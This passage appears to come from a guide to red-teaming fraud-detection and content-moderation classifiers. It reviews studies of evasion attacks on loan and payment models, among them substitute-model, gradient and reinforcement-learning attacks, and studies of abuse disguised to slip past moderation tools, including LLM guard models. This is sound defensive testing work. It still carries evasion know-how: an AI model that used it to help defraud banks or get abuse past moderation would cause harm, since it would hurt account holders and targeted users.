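The estimate assumes that the search continues in the same way, and a program that generates repetitive attacks can make it misleading. If the program adds 360 copies of a known attack, the figure drops to 4/400, or 1%, even though the search has covered nothing new. The team should therefore remove near-duplicates before calculating the figure, and calculate it separately for each search method. Tava counted two attacks as near-duplicates when their similarity in meaning was above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical.

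Before a team stops testing, it is worth giving the same tools to one person who hasn't taken part. Redwood's contractors had already produced thousands of borderline cases when a researcher found the exploding eyes after 40 minutes. If a newcomer finds a new cause of failure in an afternoon, the earlier testers had run out of ideas while the classifier still had weaknesses.

A team also needs a rule for abandoning a broken search, because a broken search finds nothing new either. Tava's program would have stopped if more than 20% of attacks were invalid three times in a row, if a success rate that had reached 50% fell to 10% or less and stayed there for four checks, or if the attacker learned nothing from six attempts in a row. Tava fixed these limits before training began, but decided later to end the experiment after 12 rounds, partly for budget reasons and after the results had started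 to look clear. Tava discloses this and warns readers not to take the confidence intervals at face value. A red team that stops early should do the same, since a search that ended for lack of money is weaker evidence than one that ended because two full rounds found nothing new.

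## Testing fraud classifiers

Fraud investigators and loan officers know a lot about which payments and loans are possible, but often as a sense of what looks wrong. A program that searches for attacks needs exact rules, and writing them may be the most useful thing an expert can do for an automated test. In one published experiment, building such rules into the attack raised the number of usable results from about four to nearly three thousand.

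### Turning experience into rules

When a lender wants to test the model that screens its loan applications, its staff can write down which values each field can take, how the fields depend on one another, and which fields an applicant can change.

| What the expert knows | What the program needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody borrows a negative amount. | Valid values: amount above 0. |
| Loans run for 36 or 60 months. | Valid values: one of the two term columns is 1 and the other is 0. |
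| A borrower's open accounts are among all the accounts they have ever had. | Relation: open accounts ≤ total accounts. |
| The lender calculates the monthly instalment. | Relation: the instalment follows from the amount, interest rate and term. |
| Applicants fill in their own income and the purpose of the loan. | Attacker can change: yes. |
| A credit bureau supplies the payment history. | Attacker can change: no. |

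The yes and no answers become a mutability mask, with a 1 for each field the attacker can change and a 0 for each one they can't. The program multiplies each proposed change by the number for that field, so a change to the payment history always becomes zero.

The instalment rule takes a little arithmetic. For a loan of P at a monthly interest rate r over t months, the instalment is

P · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

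A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.4308 / 0.4308, or about 332. A record with the same amount, rate and term but an instalment of 300 is invalid, and the lender's software could reject it before it reached the model. To get an instalment of 300 at that rate and term, the applicant could borrow only about 9,032. The rule can therefore also be used to calculate the cost of the change to a fraudster, who would receive about 968 less.

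An easy way to find mistakes in the rules is to run them on a few thousand genuine records. If many genuine loans break the instalment rule, the expert has probably forgotten to account for a fee or rounding.

The mask is harder to check, because fields often can't be sorted simply into those an attacker can change and those they can't. An applicant can write any income on a form, but a lender that asks for payslips makes a false figure harder to support. A fraudster can't alter a customer's past payments but can add new ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) describes attacks that fooled models by adding a few small purchases to the end of a customer's record. The paper's defences stopped most of these attacks, but failed against one that used a language model to generate the purchases. A team can ask its expert to mark each field as easy to change,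 hard to change or fixed, then run the test twice, once allowing changes to the hard-to-change fields and once not.

### The same attack with and without the rules

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rules matter by running one attack several times and changing only how they applied the rules. They used four public data sets.

| Data set | Records | Harmful class | Rules |
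|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the fields are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories and ranges |
| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20% | Instalment formula, relations such as open and total accounts, valid loan term |

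The Lending Club data is about credit risk rather than fraud, since the model predicts who will fail to repay. The benchmark includes it because the relations between its fields are the clearest.

On each data set, the researchers trained a small neural network, a set of decision trees built with XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two models and a logistic regression. They used a tenth of each data set, kept a fifth of that for testing, and repeated the experiments with three random seeds.

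Their main attack, CAPGD, is a relative of the projected gradient descent described in the previous section. It took ten steps and could move each numerical field by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. It needs gradients, so it gives meaningful results for the neural network but not for XGBoost. The researchers ran it in four ways:

- **Unconstrained.** The attack ignores the rules.
- **Filtered.** The attack ignores the rules, and the program then discards every invalid record.
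- **Repaired.** The program corrects the record after each step. If a step produces a loan of 9,800 with an instalment of 300, for example, the program keeps the loan and changes the instalment to 325.50. If a card becomes partly Visa and partly Mastercard, the program picks the larger part.
- **Repaired and masked.** The program also blocks changes to fields the attacker can't control.

The next table shows the average number of valid successes, meaning records that obeyed every rule and for which the model changed its answer.

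| Data set | Filtered | Repaired | Repaired and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

CCFD served as a control. It has no rules to break, and filtering changed nothing there.

Filtering left almost no successful attacks on the loans because an unconstrained attack changes the amount and the instalment separately, so the two are almost never consistent afterwards. A team that filtered its results would have reported about four successes against a model that a rule-following attack fooled thousands of times.

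On the loans, the attack succeeded more often with the mask, even though the mask left it fewer fields to change. The paper's validity rates suggest that this was because the masked attack produced fewer invalid records. Without the mask, the attack changed the model's answer on about 2,829 loans, but only 73% of those records were valid, because the program repaired the instalment but not other relations, such as the one between open and total accounts. With the mask, the attack changed almost the same number of answers (2,832), and every record was valid. The mask presumably kept the attack from changing the credit-bureau fields where it had been breaking rules. The model also relied on the remaining fields heavily enough for the attack to succeed by changing only those.

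On IEEE-CIS, the mask cut the number of changed answers from about 198 to 4. The model there depends largely on fields that a thief can't change, such as internal risk features. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a mask's effect depends on how much the fields that predict fraud overlap with those the attacker can change. They call this mask conservative, so more attacks would probably have succeeded if the expert had let the attacker change more fields.

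The rules also changed how much damage the attacks appeared to do. On Sparkov, the unconstrained attack cut the network's PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005, which would make the model useless, while the repaired and masked attack cut it only to 0.501. On IEEE-CIS, the unconstrained attack cut it from 0.433 to 0.075 and the masked one to 0.412. On the loans, both attacks cut it from 0.308 to 0.105, below the 0.2 that a random ranking would score.

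An attack success rate can't be calculated from these counts because the paper doesn't give the number of records attacked and includes changes in either direction. The 2,832 may therefore include good loans that the attack made look bad.

The limit on each change also stops the constrained attacker from switching to another type of card, shop or loan term, though a real attacker often can. Each category is encoded as a single 1 in a row of 0s. With a limit of 0.1, the 1 can fall only to 0.9 and a 0 can rise only to 0.1, so the repair restores the original category. The paper doesn't discuss this effect, which probably makes the constrained counts too low.

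### Choosing a model and a defence

The researchers used Square Attack, which also works on XGBoost, to compare all three kinds of model. Which model had the highest PR-AUC under attack depended on whether they filtered the results.

| Data set | Best against unconstrained attack | Best after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| CCFD | XGBoost | XGBoost |
| IEEE-CIS | Neural network | XGBoost |
| Lending Club | XGBoost | Ensemble |
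| Sparkov | XGBoost | XGBoost |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network fell from first place to last and XGBoost rose from last to first. The change was much smaller on the loan data, where the ensemble scored 0.367 and XGBoost 0.360 after filtering.

But a buyer shouldn't choose a model from either column. On the three data sets with rules, the neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores without any attack. So the filtered ranking is probably close to an ordinary accuracy ranking, while the unconstrained ranking favors models that resist impossible records. A buyer needs to compare models under Square Attack with the rules built in, but the study did not run that test.

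XGBoost's first place on CCFD also depends on the attack. Its PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which may have been allowed larger changes.

Zeng and colleagues also tested three defences. Adversarial training adds attacked records to the training data. Input validation limits every number to within three standard deviations of the mean, moving any number outside that range to the nearest limit. The third defence replaces the network with the ensemble. The table gives PR-AUC under the repaired and masked attack, except for CCFD, which has no rules to apply.

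| Data set | No defence | Adversarial training | Input validation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training worked best wherever there were rules. On the loan data, it raised the score under attack to about the undefended network's score without an attack. But training and testing used the same family of attack and the same limit on changes, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against other attacks.

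Input validation never helped. An attack that moves each number by a tenth of a standard deviation will rarely reach a limit set at three standard deviations. Validation may have made results worse on Sparkov because frauds often involve unusually large amounts, and reducing those amounts to the limit makes the frauds look more ordinary.

On IEEE-CIS, the mask barely lowered the neural network's score, yet an ensemble containing that kind of network scored 0.030, slightly worse than a random ranking. The paper does not explain this, and someone should repeat the test before relying on the result. The ensemble's good score on CCFD is also weak evidence, because a test set of that size contains only about ten frauds.

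The researchers acknowledge that three seeds are few for data like this. They describe their limit on changes as a stress test rather than a model of an attacker's costs, since it assigns no costs. The study's largest count of valid successes, 2,832.3, comes from the data set that isn't about fraud. The same kind of attack produced 4.3 and 13 valid successes on the two fraud data sets with rules.

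### When the inputs summarise the past

FraudBench alters the model's input columns, many of which a bank's customer can't set directly. Production systems can have a lot of these columns. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) describes a card-fraud data set with about 250 features that domain experts designed for a live system.

Suppose a customer has made two €100 transfers today and a fraudster adds one of €700. The bank's software records three transfers with a sum of €900 and a mean of €300. An attack that edits these columns directly might change the mean to €150 but leave the count at three and the sum at €900, a combination no set of transfers can produce.

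*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by generating whole transfers and letting the software calculate the columns. The researchers had about a million genuine transfers from one banking group, in two sets from 2012–13 and 2014–15, and added synthetic frauds that bank staff had helped design. They treated only the amount and time fields as fully under the attacker's control.

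The simulated attacker had access to customers' accounts and a month of their past transfers. It tried each planned transfer on a substitute detector trained on those past transfers, and sent only the ones the detector accepted. The researchers tested this attack against six detectors in three scenarios, ranging from many transfers of €2,500 to a few of €15,000. Because the bank's analysts could inspect about 1% of transfers, the researchers counted the 1% with the highest fraud scores as caught.

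| Detector | Frauds missed before the attack | Missed under attack | Victims for whom it caught something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer, in use at the bank | 88.5% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

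The first column comes from the validation data and is the baseline for the second. Banksealer missed up to 95% of the attacker's transfers, but it had already missed 88.5% of the synthetic frauds before the attack, so the attack added little. The researchers tuned the other detectors but kept the bank's own settings for Banksealer. The attack raised the random forest's miss rate far more, though the forest still missed fewer of the attacker's transfers than Banksealer did. If a report gives only the evasion rate, readers can't tell whether the attacker defeated the detector or it was already failing.

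The last column matters because one caught transfer can expose the rest. The random forest missed about six transfers in ten but still caught at least one for most victims, and Carminati and colleagues concluded that this would make the method very unattractive to a real thief. Their estimates of stolen money, such as €8.1 million from 320 victims in the €15,000 scenario, count every missed transfer, including those made after the detector had caught another from the same account, when a real bank would presumably have frozen it.

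Knowing how the bank calculated its columns helped the attacker very little. An attacker with a full copy of the detector was never caught, but could send only 31–39% of the planned transfers against the random forest, compared with 97% or more against logistic regression. The share of planned transfers sent is a useful measure for a white-box test, because the evasion rate will be 100% for every detector if the attacker can check each transfer first.

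The researchers also simulated an insider who could alter the calculated columns directly. A gradient attack fooled a neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered records also fooled a random forest trained on the same data. A team that tests a neural network in place of its real tree-based model could therefore greatly overestimate the risk from such attacks.

All the transfers came from one bank, and all the frauds were synthetic. The study also didn't compare the detectors' false positives, so the random forest, despite its advantage, may block more legitimate customers.

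### From public data to a live system

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) is unusual because it includes attacks on a system in production. The researchers developed the attacks on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applications, treating the 300 rejected ones as frauds. Their XGBoost model correctly flagged 82 applications in the test set, and they tried to get each one accepted.

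Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and the score-based ZOO failed every time at first because the attack software assumed a threshold of 0.5, while the model rejected any application with a risk score above 0.192. The programs stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5, when the model was still rejecting the application. Once the researchers entered the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time. A bank that ran the standard software without checking this setting could have concluded that its model was perfectly robust.

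Many of the first successful attacks contained impossible values, and 87% of the values that HopSkipJump produced were impossible. The researchers then made the programs correct such values during the search, by rounding to whole numbers where needed and leaving one category per field. They also barred changes to four fields, such as age and credit history. The attacks still succeeded every time. One changed only the answer about the applicant's current account, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. The researchers had assumed that applicants could change this answer. A loan officer might object that the lender can check it, especially if the lender holds the account.

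For the production test, the team trained a substitute model and used it to prepare 44 altered frauds. The live system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) without a human check. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. Cartella and colleagues withheld all details of the system for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much money the six acceptances would have cost.

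The production result of 13.6% is a better guide than the first test's 100% to what a prepared outsider might achieve, and it is above the 10% at which the card thief in the earlier example breaks even. The difference between the two results doesn't measure how much safer production systems are, because the tests used different data and targets. In the first test, the programs could also query the model they were attacking as often as they needed.

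### Attackers who learn from each payment

A thief who has just bought a stolen card number usually doesn't know the card's history. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen et al., 2025) argues that attacks requiring this history are hard to carry out on a large scale, because the thief must first infect the customer's device. It therefore divides a payment's fields into those the attacker controls, those the attacker knows but can't change, and those the attacker can't see. This division is more informative than a mask that only marks which fields the attacker can change, since a fixed field can still help an attacker who knows its value.

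Their attack, FRAUD-RLA, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and favours those that earn a reward. The program earned 1 for every approved payment and 0 for every declined one. It started with no data about genuine payments and improved over time. The target combined a model with a rule that rejected extreme values. The researchers compared FRAUD-RLA with mimicry, which copies the general pattern of genuine payments and so needs a sample of them.

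The table shows results on simulated card payments when the histories of both the customer and the shop were hidden from the attacker.

| | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on ordinary test data | 82% | 81% |
| Approved in the first 300 attempts | 24% | 80% |
| Approved in the first 1,000 | 25% | 93% |
| Approved in the first 4,000 | 28% | 97% |
| Approved with the best mimicry | 26% | 33% |

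The two models perform similarly on ordinary data, but under attack the neural network approved almost everything, while the random forest still performed well. Random forests also did best in the bank study, though against a different attack. They are therefore a reasonable first choice for a team without its own test results, but XGBoost, another tree-based method, did well or badly in FraudBench depending on the attack.

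Hiding the histories from the attacker protected the random forest but not the neural network. When the attacker controlled every field, FRAUD-RLA got 75% of payments past the forest over 4,000 attempts and 89% past the network.

The paper's tables contain several exceptions to its conclusion that FRAUD-RLA "consistently" beat mimicry. When the attacker controlled every field, mimicry got 86% of the simulated payments past the forest. On one artificial data set, mimicry succeeded every time, compared with 53% for FRAUD-RLA. Mimicry needs little computing and only a sample of genuine payments, so a red team should try it first and report it as a baseline.

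At €15 per card and five payments per card, 300 attempts cost €900 and 4,000 cost €12,000. The network's weakness shows up within 300 attempts. Against the forest, spending the extra €11,100 would have raised the average approval rate by only four percentage points.

In some ways, the experiments were easier for the attacker than a real bank would be. Half the payments in the data were fraudulent, the classifier returned every answer immediately, and no analyst reviewed anything. The attack also can't handle categorical data yet, and its developers say it is not an immediate threat to any real system. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) wrote in a book chapter that it was still unclear how well attacks developed for image recognition apply to security systems.

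### Late labels and busy analysts

Banks often learn that a payment was fraudulent long after approving it, because a cardholder may not notice for weeks. Suppose 400 frauds reach a bank in September and its system catches 300, a recall of 75%. If customers have reported only 40 of the other 100 by early October, the bank will calculate 300/340, or 88%. A red team's results don't have this problem, because the team already knows which of its own payments are fraudulent. But if it compares them with the bank's inflated recall on recent fraud, the attack will look more damaging than it was. The team should use a comparison period old enough for most reports to have arrived.

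The bank may never learn whether the payments it declined were fraudulent. A blocked fraud causes no loss for anyone to report, and a genuine customer may pay with another card instead of complaining. A change that blocks more payments can therefore appear to stop more fraud without blocking more genuine payments. The bank could roughly estimate how many declined payments were genuine by contacting a random sample of the affected customers.

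Delay also affects the attacker because, as Lunghi and colleagues noted in 2023, the bank can still block a card after approving a transaction. A decline is a clearer signal, but the thief may lose the card. A team can measure how much protection the delay gives by running the same search twice on a test copy, once with immediate final answers and once with cards that stop working the next day. If the attack does much worse in the second run, the bank depends on the delay more than it may realise.

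Researchers disagree about whether an attacker needs to fool human analysts as well as the software. Cartella and colleagues designed their attacks to avoid the fields that analysts check, and in one case this cut the number of checked fields they altered from 592 to 214. FRAUD-RLA counters that analysts see only a few suspicious payments, so getting past the software is enough. This seems right for small card payments, and the six frauds accepted in the production test needed no human approval. It is less convincing for large transfers or loans, which a person may examine whatever score the classifier gives.

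None of these studies reports how often analysts caught an altered payment. The bank study counted every fraud in the top 1% as caught, which assumes that analysts never make mistakes. A team could measure the catch rate by placing 30 altered payments among ordinary cases in a test system's review queue and recording which ones the analysts stop and how long they take.

The result also depends on how busy the analysts are. Suppose they can review 1,000 payments a day and start with the highest scores. If 300 extra payments with very high scores arrive, the 300 cases at the bottom of the usual list go through without review, even though the model and its scores haven't changed. The team should therefore repeat the review test on a busy day.

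## Testing content moderation classifiers

Moderation teams often don't know which of their classifier's decisions were mistakes, because people disagree about which posts break the rules. Fraud teams usually know which approvals were mistakes, because whether a card was stolen doesn't depend on the bank's model. Testers of a moderation classifier look for posts that it flags although the platform's written rules allow them, and posts that it lets through although the rules forbid them.

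When a classifier seems to misjudge a post, that is a model failure only if the policy clearly covers the post. Suppose a forum forbids "insulting another member" and its classifier allows "Nice parking, genius." If the forum's moderators can't agree on whether sarcasm counts as an insult, the tester has found a gap in the policy that the people who write the rules have to fix.

Longer rules don't always close such gaps. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,298 in Meta's. Extra detail settles some cases, but it also gives moderators more exceptions to weigh. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for products that generate text or images, recommends starting from the written policy and covering every point in it. A moderation team can do the same by writing test cases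 for each rule and exception.

### Settling the labels

Every test case needs a label, meaning the decision that the policy requires. A team can settle the labels in four steps:

1. Two reviewers label each case separately, without seeing the classifier's decision. They choose "remove", "keep" or "unclear" and name the rule they applied.
2. The team measures how often the reviewers agree, before they discuss anything.
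3. A third person, who did not write the attacks, looks at every case that the reviewers labelled differently or found unclear. If a reviewer overlooked a rule, this adjudicator settles the label. If the rules support both answers, the case stays unclear.
4. The unclear cases go to whoever owns the policy. The team reports how many there are but doesn't count them as model failures.

Suppose the forum also allows criticism of what people do, and allows members to repeat an insult in order to object to it.

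| Post | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Settled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a fool like you would park there." | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| "Parking across a ramp is selfish." | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| "Please stop calling Sam a clown." | Remove | Keep | Keep. The first reviewer overlooked the rule on repeating insults. |
| "Nice parking, genius." | Remove | Keep | Unclear. The rules don't mention sarcasm. |
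| "You muppet! See you at football." | Keep | Unclear | Unclear. It depends on whether the two are friends. |

The classifier has failed if it removes the post defending Sam. If it allows the sarcastic post, the team has learned only that the rules need another sentence. For the football post, a better rule wouldn't help unless the classifier's input also shows who is talking to whom.

Raw agreement makes reviewers look too reliable when violations are rare. If two reviewers each remove three posts out of 100 but choose different ones, they agree on 94 posts without agreeing on a single violation. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

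κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each removes posts. In this case pₑ is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.942, so κ is about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. If two other reviewers remove 42 and 38 posts, with 30 in common, they agree on only 80 posts, but their κ is 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

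Unclear cases are common even in research data. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and read about 2,000 of the apparent errors. Depending on the service, they marked 9% to 18% of these as "unsure", because they couldn't tell whether the post was hateful, needed more context or couldn't explain the error. They thought the data set's own label was wrong for another 2% to 13%. Agreement between them was about κ = 0.6, even after they excluded posts that one of them had marked as unsure. A team that counts every mismatch between a classifier and a public data set as a model failure will therefore include many unclear cases and labelling errors.

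### HateCheck and its clear answers

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced functional tests for hate speech. A functional test is a group of short cases that all check one ability, such as telling a threat from a quoted threat. The researchers interviewed 21 people at 16 non-governmental organisations that deal with online hate. Most of the interviewees had been targets of it themselves. Several complained that moderation systems also flag people who quote abuse to condemn it, so the researchers added tests for this. They first listed 59 abilities and kept 29, of which 18 concern hateful posts and 11 concern harmless posts that resemble them.

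Five annotators labelled each case. The researchers dropped every case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with any others built from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases. The table shows the accuracy of two commercial systems of the time, Perspective and SiftNinja, on some of the tests.

| Content of the test | Correct answer | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
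| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| Dehumanising statements | Hateful | 98.6% | 10.0% |
| Hateful phrases that a negation makes harmless | Not hateful | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to denounce it | Not hateful | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 28.4% | 18.5% |

If the test had included only threats and dehumanising statements, Perspective would have looked nearly perfect. SiftNinja did well on most of the harmless posts, but mainly because it flagged so few posts of any kind. The scores are too old to describe current systems, but they show why a test needs both harmful and harmless posts.

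HateCheck contains only cases with clear answers. It leaves out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and it also excludes images and anything that depends on a conversation. This makes it a fair test of the model boundary, but a good score doesn't show how a classifier handles the disputed posts that take up moderators' time.

Translation creates another gap in the tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended them to ten languages but dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. A platform that relied on translated tests would need speakers of those languages to write new ones for reclaimed words.

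### Sending hate to an empty stream

Testing a live platform with hateful messages could hurt the people who read them. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, an audit of AutoMod, the tool that streamers on the video platform Twitch use to filter live chat. They created streams that only the research team could see and ran three bots in each. One bot sent messages, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and the third recorded which ones AutoMod held back and why.

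The researchers collected more than 107,000 comments from four research data sets and sent about 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch repeatedly banned their bots, and the researchers needed 30 developer accounts to finish. Some messages reached neither recording bot. Most of these contained certain slurs, so the researchers suspect a separate filter removed them before they reached AutoMod. A platform's own team could check this in the logs.

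At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. On two data sets of implicit hate, which insults people without using slurs, it caught 6% and 7%. The labels came from the data sets, not from Twitch's policy, so some of the misses may be disagreements about what counts as hate. But in another data set, AutoMod caught only 19% of the messages that all the annotators had found offensive, which is hard to explain by such disagreements.

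The researchers then took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod blocked all 110 edited messages, although the originals had also violated the policy.

Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering or affectionate sense when the intent is clear, so the researchers also tested harmless speech. They chose 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had a language model write educational or empowering statements containing them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The policy explicitly allows such statements, so blocking them is a model failure. But with only 20 phrases, all chosen for being sensitive, the figures don't measure how often AutoMod blocks ordinary users who talk about their own communities. Stricter settings improved AutoMod's performance on the main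 data by only about 1.1%.

One of the audit's tests is weaker than it seems. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. They concluded that AutoMod doesn't take the conversation into account. But if the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones, adding them shouldn't change the decisions of a system that does take it into account. A better test would put the same message into two conversations that give it different meanings, such as teasing between friends and a pile-on against a stranger.

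### Singlish and the limits of a global policy

Singlish is a variety of English spoken in Singapore that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe building RabakBench, a set of test cases in Singlish and three other languages. They collected comments from local forums and turned some of them into requests like those people send to chatbots. They also had one language model write posts to fool five moderation systems while another suggested improvements. The models looked for harmless posts that the systems flagged as well as harmful ones they missed. A person then threw out posts that made no sense or didn't match how Singaporeans talk.

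Labelling everything by hand would have cost too much, so six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 examples. The researchers used these to choose three language models, which labelled all 1,341 Singlish cases by majority vote. Each model's κ with the human consensus was between 0.68 and 0.72. That is fairly good agreement, but 50 examples is a small sample for judging whether the other labels can be trusted. The researchers then translated the cases into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and kept the Singlish labels.

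The study tested 13 moderation systems and reported F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The table shows F1 multiplied by 100.

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
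| Perspective | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

The near-zero scores mean that those systems caught almost nothing in Tamil. The high scores are harder to interpret. Because 76.6% of the cases are unsafe, a system that flagged every post would score 86.8, more than any system's average. A high F1 is therefore weak evidence that a system avoids flagging harmless Singlish. The test was also harder for some systems than for others. Four of the 13 were among the five that the attacking models had targeted, while gpt-oss-safeguard received RabakBench's own definitions as its policy.

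Local knowledge matters for both boundaries. Singlish speakers use a phrase about jumping onto the railway track to express frustration, and most of the systems treated it as a sign of self-harm. Someone from Singapore would recognise this as a false alarm, but an outsider might agree with the classifier. RabakBench also bases its list of protected traits on Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, which do not include sexuality, so it classifies abuse about someone's sexuality as insults rather than hate. A tester who used another country's definition would wrongly report these labels as errors.

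The Twitch audit shows why testers should know a community as well as its language. Whether a sensitive word is abusive or affectionate depends on who uses it with whom, and members of the group can usually judge this better than outsiders. However, neither study compared local testers with outsiders.

### How many generated cases are valid

Programs that rewrite abusive text can remove some of the abuse. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automated attacks that alter toxic comments by changing letters or replacing words. In one case, a program turned a complaint about idiots displaying their stupidity into a sentence about organisations displaying their achievements. The target model correctly classified the new sentence as harmless, but the program wrongly counted the attempt as a success.

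The attacks produced 936,742 examples, which the researchers filtered in several steps. At each step, people checked a random sample of 200 for toxicity and for whether a person could plausibly have written the text. Three people judged each quality, and a fourth decided when they disagreed.

| After this step | Examples left | Toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
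| Removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Checking grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Removing unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Removing text that models judged non-toxic | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Nearly half the raw examples were duplicates, and about one in nine was no longer toxic. The last filter helped, but if the samples are representative, it removed about 104,000 toxic examples along with about 33,000 harmless ones. The filter consists of models that recognise toxicity, so it probably discarded many of the subtle cases most useful for testing another toxicity model. As with rejected payments, someone should read a sample of what the filter discards.

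Filtering can't add kinds of abuse that the program never generated. In the experiment by Lal and colleagues, programs had to find a missing kind of abuse, which in this comparison was attacks on someone's identity. When a language model listed the kinds of toxicity it found in the example comments, 13% of its new comments were identity attacks. When it drew on its general knowledge of abuse in online forums instead, the share rose to between 20% and 26%. Lal and colleagues suggest that experts could supply the list. They didn't test this, but a moderator's list of current abuse would be an easy starting point.

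### Ways of disguising abuse

People disguise abuse in several ways, and a test plan should include cases for each. A team shouldn't publish the ones that work.

Altered spelling is the easiest evasion tactic to automate. Perspective scored between 68% and 89% on HateCheck's five tests of misspelled hate, compared with 99% on the plainest correctly spelled hate. In the Twitch audit, some alterations reduced AutoMod's detection of 50 sensitive phrases from 100% to 4%, although it still recognised nearly all the altered versions of the most common slurs. Someone should check that the altered text is still readable to the person it is meant to hurt.

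Coded terms replace a word that the classifier recognizes with one that only some readers understand. Of the missed posts that Hartmann and colleagues read, 8% to 15% referred to the targeted group by an indirect or unfamiliar name, and another 19% to 28% contained implicit hate.

Context can turn an ordinary sentence into abuse. A street name can be a threat if the conversation shows who is hiding there, as in the earlier example of a woman's new address. Testers therefore have to submit whole conversations and check whether the classifier receives the earlier messages.

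A caption and a photograph can each look harmless alone but be insulting together. A platform that sends the text to one classifier and the image to another may miss the insult even if both classifiers work well. For their Bluesky data set, Majumdar and colleagues had people judge each post's text and images together, and people who label test data need to do the same. They also need the protections for testers described earlier.

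### Blocking people who did nothing wrong

A classifier that wrongly removes posts can silence the same groups it is supposed to protect. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services both missed toxic comments and flagged harmless ones. On one data set, Google's service missed only 1.8% of toxic comments but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. On another, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the toxic ones. In a set of 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

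This was partly because the services reacted to the names of groups. The researchers replaced the name of a majority group in sentences with that of a minority, leaving everything else the same. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, while terms for LGBTQ+ people as a whole raised it by 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, an increase of 0.24 is enough to block a harmless sentence that would otherwise score 0.3. This test is easy to copy because testers don't have to judge what is hateful and only need sentences in which the replacement shouldn't matter.

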